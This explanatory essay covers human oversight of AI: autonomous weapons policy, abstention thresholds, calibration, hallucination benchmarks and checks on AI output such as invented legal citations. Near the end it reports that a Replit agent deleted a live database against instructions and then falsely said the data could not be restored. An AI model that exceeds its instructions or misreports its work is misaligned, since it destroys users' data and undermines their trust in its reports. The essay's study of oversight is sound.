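When a weapon kills the wrong person, nobody can undo the error. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed whether AI systems should choose and attack targets without human approval.

Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy on the terms that AI vendors must accept. The Pentagon then demanded that Anthropic permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused on 26 February, a day before the deadline.

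In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), objected to using current frontier AI systems to run fully autonomous weapons because the systems were "simply not reliable enough" and proper safeguards did not yet exist. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He called the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital and said fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but Amodei said the Pentagon had not accepted.

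This second premise of the argument for refusal is implicitly temporary. Its weakness is that Amodei gave no error rate or threshold, so it is hard to say what would count as reliable enough. AI systems have become much more capable since February, but success at mathematics or programming is only indirect evidence of how well they can identify targets while an enemy tries to deceive them.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the opposing view on a podcast in March, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He said the military was working out different levels of autonomy for different levels of risk. One of his examples was a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. He argued that a human operator might not be able to tell what to shoot at, while an autonomous interceptor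 in space would pose little risk to anyone. Another example was a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep.

The fact that a human check would come too late can support either Anthropic's case for keeping AI out or Michael's case for letting it in. The expected-cost comparison helps because the consequences of false positives and false negatives differ so much between cases. If no interceptor is fired at a real missile, a city may be lost. Firing at a harmless object usually just wastes an interceptor, though hitting another country's satellite would be worse. When a drone hunts individual fighters in a town, a false positive kills a civilian, while a false negative often lets a fighter get away. Bainbridge's advice that very fast failures need a reliable automatic response therefore fits the missile much better than the drone.

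The two sides may have been closer on particular weapons than their public statements suggest. Michael said that Anthropic had offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but that such exceptions were no use because nobody could predict every need for the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of this account. If it is roughly right, much of the dispute was about whether the company that built the model or the government that uses it in war should decide which uses are too dangerous.

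The government responded by excluding the company. In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. Neither opinion determines whether AI is reliable enough to choose targets.

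On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has, since 2018, reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

The refusal has changed which companies supply the Pentagon more than it has changed the Pentagon's plans. Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted its terms. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work to other companies' models. A provider can keep its own product out of a use it objects to, but it can't prevent that use if competitors are willing to supply it.

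The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) revised Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that people can exercise this judgment beforehand, by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon, and need not control it manually.

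The directive requires most autonomous weapons to undergo realistic testing and to get approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The weapons must also keep to the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off the attack or ask the operator for input. Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review, including those that protect a staffed base from sudden attack, if they target objects rather than people and an operator supervises them. Michael's anti-drone laser would probably qualify if an operator on the base supervised it.

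Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous under the directive only because doctrine and policy restrict how they are used. A commander under pressure could lift those restrictions without changing the weapon, so its testers need to know how it behaves without an operator, even if nobody plans to use it that way.

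The rule is also under revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that he was concerned a rapid rewrite could compress testing or limit the judgment of commanders and operators. Testing is the only way to bound a weapon's error rate before it is used, so cutting it short would strengthen the case for refusal. The Pentagon is under pressure to move quickly. It wants a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

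OpenAI takes a position close to the directive's in its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*. It will not support systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". It does not require a human decision on every action, but people must make an informed choice about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints. OpenAI also promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate much of the targeting process, even if a person makes the final decision. This addresses a gap in a ban on fully autonomous weapons, because an officer who reads a faulty AI summary can still approve a strike that kills the wrong people.

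Limits set in advance reduce the harm from errors only if they still fit the situation when the weapon fires. Suppose a commander authorises drones to destroy armoured vehicles in an area of ten square kilometres for one hour, after reports that all civilians have left. In open desert, the worst likely error is an attack on a wreck. But if the area is farmland and a family returns on a tractor after 20 minutes, the commander's decision rests on a fact that is no longer true, and the drones may be unable to recognise the change. The commander could shorten the hour, have someone watch the area with the power to call off the attack, or decide not to use the weapon on farmland.

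## Letting the AI handle only some of the cases

A benefits office can let an AI system decide the claims it will probably get right and send the rest to caseworkers. When the system declines to answer or act on a case, it *abstains*. The case then goes to a person, which engineers call *escalation*. A language model can abstain by stating that it does not know, or separate software can hold back any output whose confidence score falls below a threshold that the deployer has set. Similarly, researchers in the Swedish breast-screening trial used the AI's risk score to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist.

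### Where to set the threshold

C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970, in a paper on pattern recognition called *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. The rule applies the expected-cost comparison to one case at a time. Chow gave each rejected case a fixed cost. Because human reviewers also make mistakes, the version below adds the cost of their errors. Let

- *p* be the probability that the AI's output is wrong in this case
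- *h* be the probability that the case still comes out wrong after human review
- *E* be the error cost
- *r* be the cost of a review

Using the output without review costs *p* × *E* on average, and reviewing it costs *r* + *h* × *E*. Review is the cheaper option when *p* × *E* is greater than *r* + *h* × *E*. Dividing by *E* gives the rule:

send the case to a person when *p* > *r*/*E* + *h*

Suppose a review costs €30, an error costs €3,000 and reviewers err on 2% of cases. The threshold for review is then a 3% chance of error (1% + 2%). A claim with a 5% chance of error costs an average of €150 without review and €90 with it, so it should go to a caseworker. A claim with a 1% chance of error costs an average of only €30 without review, so the system should decide it.

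The threshold falls as errors become more costly, but never below the reviewers' own error rate, because review adds to the harm when reviewers err more often than the system. The threshold is 2.1% if an error costs €30,000 and still just over 2% if it costs €3 million, so high stakes alone do not justify a review.

An office may also need several review thresholds. With the earlier figures of €4,000 for a wrongful denial and €500 for a wrongful grant, it should review proposed denials with more than a 2.75% chance of error, but proposed grants only when that chance exceeds 8%. Anthropic's exemption for favourable decisions follows the same logic.

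### When the confidence score is wrong

Applying the rule correctly requires the true probability of error, but the office has only an estimate, often from the system itself. The rule therefore depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

Suppose a model assigns 99% confidence to a group of claims but is right on only 90% of them. The software calculates a 1% chance of error, which is below the 3% threshold, and skips the review. The expected cost of errors is then €300 per claim, against €90 with review. Over 1,000 such claims, the office loses €210,000 by trusting the score.

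Poor calibration does this damage only when it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold. If the model assigns 80% confidence to claims it gets right 90% of the time, they still go to a caseworker because both figures are below the threshold. Good calibration alone isn't enough. A model that assigns 95% confidence to every claim and is right on 95% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't separate safe claims from risky ones, so the office would have to review them all.

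An office can correct a misleading confidence score by checking past cases. If claims marked "99%" turn out to have been right only 90% of the time, it can treat later "99%" scores as 90%. The office needs to check a fair number of cases to do this. To be 95% confident that claims marked "99%" have an error rate below 3%, it would have to check 99 of them and find no errors.

### How often current models guess

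Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures a cruder version of this ability by checking whether a model declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test, which began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Each question has a short, exact answer. The models cannot look anything up and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another AI model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

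The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. The firm's current results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines it as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all the questions it answered.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

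A model with a high hallucination rate can still give fairly reliable answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the current test, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, but only about one in eight of its answers was wrong. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate of 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, so most of its answers were wrong. For the threshold rule, the share of wrong answers among those the deployer would use matters more than the hallucination rate.

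The net score also encourages more risk-taking than is acceptable in many high-stakes uses. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and declining earns nothing, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The office in the example needs 97%. The test would have to deduct about 32 points for a wrong answer to match that threshold.

These results are a poor guide to how often a model would err on a particular deployer's cases, because the questions are deliberately hard and a model in use can often search for the answer. The test also does not record numerical confidence, so it does not measure whether answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. A deployer has to test that with its own system on its own cases.

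### Testing a delegation rule before using it

In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) offer a way to let the AI handle only some of the cases, with a statistical guarantee. Their method is for systems in which one model writes an answer and a second model, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. The first model can then revise its answer, for up to ten rounds in their main experiment.

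A delegation rule consists of a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. The system releases the first answer that reaches the score within the allowed rounds. If none does, the case goes to a human expert. The method selects a rule in five steps:

1. The organisation chooses the highest error rate it will tolerate among released answers, the risk it will accept of choosing a rule that exceeds that rate, and a set of candidate rules. Cho and Sun used 5%, 10% and 30 candidates, made up of three minimum scores and ten round limits.
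2. It runs the system on pilot cases, picking one of the minimum scores at random for each case. Whenever an answer reaches that score, an expert marks it right or wrong.
3. For each rule, it calculates how likely the experts would be to find so few errors if the rule's true error rate were 5%. A very low probability is evidence that the true rate is below 5%.
4. It tightens the standard of proof to allow for testing 30 rules at once, since a bad rule could otherwise pass by luck.
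5. From the approved rules, it selects the one that appears to automate the most cases. If it can approve none, every case goes to a person.

With these settings, 88 released answers without an error are enough to approve a rule that allows all ten rounds. If the experts find one error, the number rises to 128.

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, using corrected benchmark answers in place of experts' judgements. The system's answers were right 54% of the time in the first round and 89% in the tenth. Releasing all the tenth-round answers would have led to more than twice the tolerated error rate.

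The verifier's scores alone were not a safe basis for releasing answers. When Cho and Sun released answers that had scored at least 0.95 five times in a row, 5.7% were wrong. When they instead required a perfect score three times in a row, they found no errors on the test questions but could automate only 1.3% of them.

With 1,000 expert evaluations, the new method automated only 2.5% of the test questions on average, because it approved no rule in 27 of 30 runs. With 5,000, it automated 24%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. The rule it chose was nearly always to release an answer that got one perfect score within ten rounds.

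This is a lot of checking for a modest amount of automation. If an organisation did the 5,000 evaluations solely for the pilot, it would have to process about 21,000 further cases before the automation saved as many reviews. The checking adds less work if experts can judge the AI's answers on cases they have to decide anyway. A better system would also need fewer evaluations, since the model used here was small and had its reasoning switched off.

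On 1,676 especially hard questions, the method approved no rule at the 5% tolerance, even with 800 evaluations. Of the answers that first scored at least 0.90 after a revision, 25% were wrong. The strictest rule had an error rate of about 1.5%, but too few answers qualified for 800 evaluations to show that it met the tolerance. A deployer could therefore have a good rule but not enough evidence to use it.

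The evidence needed grows quickly as a rule's true error rate approaches the limit. In simulations, a rule five percentage points below the limit needed 600 evaluations, while a rule one point below it needed 16,300. Cho and Sun proved that no method can avoid this growth. Very low limits also require a lot of evidence. Under the same approval standard, a 0.1% limit would take about 4,500 released answers without an error, which helps explain why it is hard to show that catastrophic errors are rare enough.

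The guarantee assumes that the experts' judgements are correct, that the models do not change and that later cases resemble the pilot cases. It also limits only the average error rate across released answers, whereas Chow's rule considers each case. The released answers could therefore meet the 5% limit even if 40% of those on self-employed people's claims were wrong, provided that these claims made up a tenth of those released and the rest contained no errors.

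### Giving people part of a judgement

Another option is to split the work within a case between the AI and a person. A surveyor might let software estimate a house's floor area from photographs but inspect the roof in person. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, worked out which parts of a judgement a person should assess when there is time for only a few.

Their method starts with past cases in which both AI and people scored every part. For each part, it uses the AI's scores to predict the human score and keeps the remainder that the AI's scores cannot explain. It then estimates how strongly this remainder affects the final result. In the simplest version,

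value of asking a person = (effect of the remainder on the result)² × variance of the remainder

Suppose software and human inspectors both score restaurant kitchens. If the software always rates cleanliness one point too high, an inspector's cleanliness score adds nothing, because subtracting a point corrects the software's score. But if the software gives every kitchen the same score for food storage while inspectors' scores vary widely, an inspector's storage score is valuable if storage affects the final grade. If inspectors' storage scores have a variance of 4 and each point changes the final grade by 0.5, the value of an inspector's score is 0.5² × 4 = 1.

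The formula assumes that the scores combine linearly and that people assess the same parts in every case. Tan and colleagues also tested versions that adapt to each case, but these did slightly worse on their data.

The researchers studied 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They divided peer review into ten aspects and tried to predict each paper's average reviewer score on a ten-point scale, using cheap models that are now well behind the best. When they prompted one model, GPT-5-mini, for an overall score directly, it was off by 1.87 points on average and recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected.

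A statistical model that used only GPT-5-mini's ten aspect scores was off by about 0.70 points. The error was 0.481 with human scores for all ten aspects instead, and 0.475 with GPT-5-mini's scores plus human scores for just three aspects. The method chose the same three for every paper: strength of the evidence, originality and significance. A sensible editor might have picked these without any statistics, but human scores for three random aspects gave much worse results. So did human scores for the aspects on which people and the AI seemed most likely to disagree.

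The result is probably optimistic because no reviewer scored the aspects separately. An AI model extracted the aspect scores from old reviews, which also supplied the overall score the researchers were trying to predict. When they used one reviewer's text to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still provided 89% to 94% of the improvement available from all ten. The study measures only agreement with past reviewers, who may have been wrong about the papers. Tan and colleagues also do not claim to save reviewers any particular amount of time, since somebody still has to read the paper.

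The method never chose ethics as a factor for a person to assess, which is the most worrying result for high-stakes work. Fewer than 4% of reviews discussed ethics, so human scores for it hardly varied and the formula gave it almost no value. A rare but grave problem, such as a drug allergy in a patient's file, could be left out for the same reason. Tan and colleagues recommend always having a person assess such factors, whatever value the formula gives them. In their tests, this added one question per paper and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions.

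### Objections to splitting the work

One objection is that people are left with the hardest cases. The 2% error rate in the threshold example might hold for a normal mix of claims, but caseworkers who see only the difficult ones might err on 10%. The correct threshold for those claims would then be 11%, and sending caseworkers a claim on which the AI has a 5% chance of error would raise the claim's expected cost from €150 to €330. The office therefore has to measure caseworkers' accuracy on the cases they will receive and allow for the extra time those cases take. The objection is weaker when the cases that are hard for the AI differ from those that are hard for people. For example, a caseworker may have no trouble with a creased, handwritten letter that the software cannot read.

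Staff may also lose practice. Bainbridge's warning about plant operators applies to caseworkers too, who may lose their sense of what a normal claim looks like once they stop seeing ordinary ones. A partial remedy is to send them a random sample of the claims that the system would otherwise decide. If those claims have a 1% chance of error, each review adds €60 to the expected cost, so reviewing one in twenty adds €3 per claim. Tan and colleagues also recommend random reviews, but to find AI errors in the parts that people normally skip. They advise getting the person's own judgement before showing them the AI's reasoning. Neither they nor Cho and Sun tested whether random reviews preserve skill.

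The third objection is that real cases drift away from those used to set the threshold. A new benefit or a rise in unemployment can change who applies, and the old error rates may no longer hold. The change was small in the peer-review study, where a rule based on 2019 papers worked almost as well on papers from 2021. But two years at one conference is an easy test, because the rules for what counts as a good paper had not changed.

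The AI system can change as well, sometimes overnight. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Settings can also affect the rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. An office that switches models or settings therefore needs to retest its threshold, even if the new model is better overall.

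Drift can also overload the reviewers. Suppose an office has enough caseworkers to review 20% of claims, and a change in the law makes the AI abstain on 40%. Claimants then wait longer, and managers may be tempted to raise the threshold until the queue disappears. The formula supports some increase, because delay is part of the cost of review. But if the new claims are also harder for the AI, its confidence scores may now be too high, and the office could automate the claims that most need a person.

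## Checking individual outputs before anyone relies on them

Once a case goes to a person, that person has to find out whether the AI's output is right, and reading it is often not enough. Reading can show whether the text makes sense, but verifying it requires comparing it with something outside the text that would not match if the text were wrong, such as a source document, a fresh calculation or the thing it describes. A lawyer can read a brief five times without discovering that one of the cases it cites does not exist.

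### Kinds of check

Suppose a council asks an AI system for a report on the town's buses and for a new timetable. Staff could check the results in five ways, which run roughly from weakest to strongest.

The weakest check is *plausibility*, in which a reader compares the output with what they already know. If a report puts bus journeys in a town of 80,000 people at 560 million a year, somebody will probably notice, but nobody will notice if it puts them at 5.6 million when the true figure is 4.9 million.

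*Tracing* each claim to its source catches more. A staff member looks for the 5.6 million figure in the transport department's statistics. This exposes invented sources, misquotations and figures from the wrong year. It misses errors in the source itself. It also misses facts the report left out, because they have no footnote to check.

Staff can also *recompute* a result without looking at the AI's method, for example by working out the growth rate again from the ticket counts. This catches mistakes in arithmetic and logic, but it misses faulty ticket counts and any wrong assumption that both calculations share, such as treating a journey with one change as two journeys.

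Some claims can't be checked against a source or by calculation. If the report attributes the growth to cheaper fares, the council can ask a transport planner for a *second opinion*. The planner should answer before seeing the AI's explanation, because people tend to anchor on a recommendation. If the planner thinks a car park closure caused the growth, staff need to investigate further, since the disagreement doesn't show who is right. Even if the planner and the AI agree, both may be wrong for the same reason.

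A *formal test or proof* is the strongest check where it applies. A short program can check that no shift in the timetable has a driver working longer than the law allows. When software has to handle endless different inputs, a mathematical proof can cover all of them, while tests cover only the ones somebody tried. But tests and proofs establish only that the output meets a written specification. If the specification doesn't say that the last bus must wait for the last train, a timetable that strands passengers every night will pass.

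### When a check pays

Let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong and *E* the error cost, as before. Let *d* be the chance that a check reveals an error that is there, and *c* what the check costs. Then

net benefit of a check = *p* × *d* × *E* − *c*

If 5% of outputs are wrong, each error costs €3,000 and each check costs €30, then checking saves an average of €90 per output when it catches 80% of errors, but loses €15 when it catches only 10%. A quick read-through that cannot reveal the error therefore wastes money, even when errors are expensive.

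Using the AI and checking its output must also take less time than doing the work from scratch. If a translator needs four hours to translate a contract and five to compare a machine translation with the original line by line, they should usually translate it themselves.

Legal citations are easy to check. Finding a suitable case can take hours, but looking it up takes a minute or two, and the search will not find a case that was invented.

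A summary of a long document is much harder to check. Suppose an AI system reduces a 200-page medical file to two pages. A doctor can trace every sentence in the summary back to the file fairly quickly. But the doctor has to read the whole file to find out whether the summary left out a penicillin allergy on page 143, and the summary was meant to save that work. A quicker partial check is to list the facts that no summary may omit and search the file for them, but this catches only the omissions that somebody thought to list.

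Summaries also mix different kinds of statement. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that someone reading a thermometer knows the output is a temperature, whereas a reviewer of AI-written text must first work out whether a passage is a fact, an inference or an opinion. "The patient stopped taking the tablets" might be something a nurse recorded or something the model inferred from a missed appointment. The reviewer needs to trace a recorded statement to its source and judge whether an inferred one is reasonable.

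A prediction about a person may be impossible to check when it is made. If a landlord's software predicts that an applicant will fall behind on the rent, the landlord can verify the applicant's income and make sure the credit record belongs to the right person, but can't verify the prediction itself. If the landlord turns the applicant away, nobody will ever find out whether the prediction was right. Evidence that such predictions are accurate has to come from the system's error rate over many cases.

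### Invented citations in court

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to show a judge what the law is, and each citation includes a reference that lets anyone find the decision. Since 2023, courts around the world have caught lawyers and people representing themselves citing decisions that AI systems made up.

The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in New York. As Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such rulings, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers defended them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had kept defending the cases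 instead of correcting the record.

The leading English case concerned a homeless man who wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed its decision on his application. A trainee barrister's written argument cited five decisions that did not exist, one of them under the reference number of a real dispute over a charity's business rates. The argument also treated the council's power to provide housing as a duty. The barrister denied using AI, and nobody could find a source for the cases. A judge ordered the barrister and the instructing law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

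At a higher-level hearing of *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) ruled that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. Sharp told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure everyone complies. The court found enough evidence to consider proceedings for contempt, which can lead to prison, but decided not to start them.

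*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 such cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. The number per quarter has fallen this year, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and does not think there are many cases, all things considered. AI use has probably not fallen, since *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

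The database includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it, so the true number is higher. Opposing lawyers have a reason to look for mistakes in court filings, but scientific papers usually face no such opponent. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented references. Journals and the moderators of preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

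### The rulings and rules of 2026

The errors have also become harder to spot. In February, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief that contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Nearly all the quotations cited real decisions, so checking that the cases existed would have missed them. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, observed that false quotations from real cases are now common. The counts have fallen since then, although Elrod thought the problem was getting worse.

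In March, the federal appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan imposed heavier penalties after finding more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in one set of appeals. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that two lawyers had to pay $15,000 each, plus their opponents' legal fees and double costs. The court did not determine whether they had used AI. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn*, Judge John Bush (2026) adopted a standard that applies either way, under which no filing should contain a citation, from any source, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified".

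Before imposing the penalties, the court had ordered the lawyers to supply a copy of every case they cited, with the quoted passages highlighted. They refused and called the order void. The order was sensible because nobody can highlight a passage without opening the case and finding it. A court that required this with every brief would be asking for evidence that someone had checked the citations, as well as a promise that they had.

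Most new court rules require a promise that filings have been checked. From January 2027, the appeals court in Denver will require lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the court may respond to violations by ignoring the affected argument, striking the document, dismissing the appeal or imposing fines. The State Bar of Wisconsin explains in *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule* that a lawyer's signature in Florida now counts as a statement that they have verified the authorities. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes a broader rule that also covers AI-produced evidence.

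Other courts instead regulate the use of AI itself. According to Yeary (2026), one federal district in Texas requires filers to disclose AI use on the first page, and one in North Carolina prohibits AI in filings. Disclosure gives readers reason to be suspicious but leaves the checking to them. A ban is hard to enforce and also rules out careful use.

The court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi had considered a certificate like Denver's and decided against it, because lawyers already had a duty to file accurate documents. The objection is fair, and someone who signs a brief without checking it may well sign a certificate the same way. Still, a certificate reminds people to check when they need to do it. That includes people without a lawyer, who account for most of the cases in Charlotin's database and may not know the duty exists. Nobody will know whether the Denver rule works until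 it has been in force for a while.

### Why the errors continue

After *Mata*, the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to deter lawyers from repeating the mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that expectation naive. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in October, more than a year after the *Ayinde* judgment (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

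If each citation has a 1% chance of being invented, a brief with 30 of them has a 26% chance of containing at least one fake. A lawyer who looks up the first ten will usually find them all real and may stop there. Better models reduce the risk, but even at 0.1% per citation, about 3% of such briefs would contain a fake.

Lawyers can also have a financial incentive to skip checks. Suppose a thorough check takes three hours that a lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 an hour, and skipping it carries a 2% chance of a $5,000 fine. The check costs $900 in lost billing and saves an expected $100 in fines. Damage to the lawyer's reputation and penalties like those in Tennessee narrow this gap. But much of the harm from an error falls on the client, the opponent and the court, so a lawyer who considers only the fine will check too little.

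When several people work on a document, each may assume that another has checked it. Haringey Law Centre routinely relied on specialist barristers without verifying their citations, and its staff had not considered that a barrister would cite cases that did not exist. The centre's chief executive has since told colleagues to check every citation.

People may also believe they have consulted a source when they have only read more AI output. The lawyer in the Texas case attributed the false quotations to "publicly available versions" of the decisions, but two of the databases they named were AI products. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that search real cases before answering. Those tools are now old, but people still need to check an AI summary of a judgment against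 the judgment itself.

Finally, some people do a weaker check than the error requires. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants told the court that a brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the lawyer responsible filed a correction the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The lawyer probably knew the risk, as chair of the AI subcommittee at a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 staff. The court made the lawyer pay $2,500 personally.

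Software can do the easiest part of checking citations, which is confirming that the cited cases exist. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs a free service that compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million and flags the ones it cannot find. Courts could run a check like this on every filing. It would have to compare case names as well as citation numbers, because the fake case in *Ayinde* had a real number. Flagged citations would also need a second check, since no collection is complete.

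Hicks says it takes a careful read to tell whether a real case supports the argument, which a lookup cannot establish. Catching other mistakes requires a service that tracks overturned decisions, or a lawyer who knows the client. Hicks cites new tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points the client did not need to give up. As invented cases become rarer, these kinds of errors will make up a larger share of those that remain. Some of the fall in Charlotin's count may be due to judges missing them.

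Judges cannot easily make up for lawyers who don't check their filings. Naito models the review workload as the number of documents multiplied by the time each takes to review. If that workload grows by 30% a year, a one-time doubling of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. The 30% is an illustration, and Naito has not fitted the model to any court. But the calculation is a good reason to make whoever files a document responsible for checking it, since filers' capacity grows with the number of filings.

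### The Deloitte report

Consultants have made the same mistake. In 2025, under a contract worth about A$440,000, Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on the computer system that penalizes job seekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a colleague. It also contained an invented quotation from a court case about Robodebt.

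Deloitte published a corrected version in October that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but a client pays for such a report because it cannot easily redo the analysis, and the references are among the few parts it can check quickly. If nobody at the firm opened them, the client has reason to doubt the analysis too.

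The following June, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that another big consultancy had published a report full of AI hallucinations.

### Checks on AI-written code

Code is easier to verify than most text because people can run it. Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026), in *What Should I Do?*, drew 35 guidelines for using AI from the views of 860 Microsoft developers. A year later, they tested the guidelines on 258 developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer. Developers said they would apply the guidelines by giving AI work that can be verified and keeping judgement and accountability for themselves. Most wanted to adopt the guidelines, but few of the Microsoft staff invited to the second survey answered, and the study did not measure whether the guidelines prevent faults.

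Passing tests are weaker evidence that code works when the same AI wrote both the code and the tests. Suppose a library wants to charge a fee for books more than 30 days late, and the AI takes this to mean 30 working days. It uses working days in both the program and the test, so the program passes. A person should therefore write at least the most important tests, or check that the expected results in the AI's tests are correct.

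Usually, another developer then reads the code before it goes live. Choudhuri and colleagues note that this practice relies on the author understanding the code. Developers who submit AI-written code may not understand it, and there is often more of it than reviewers can get through. Using AI can therefore save time on writing code but add time to reviewing it.

An AI agent can do damage before anyone reviews its actions. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

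The agent's action and its report were both wrong, and they needed different checks. Lemkin could verify the report by trying the restoration. The deletion needed a check before it happened, and an instruction in a chat window could not block it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The company also began work on a mode that lets the agent plan and discuss changes but not make them.

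When an agent works on a copy of the live system, a person can test its changes and compare them with the original before applying them. This works only if the agent has no credentials that let it reach the live system another way, and it does not help if the person approves a harmful change without reviewing it.

### Using a second AI as the checker

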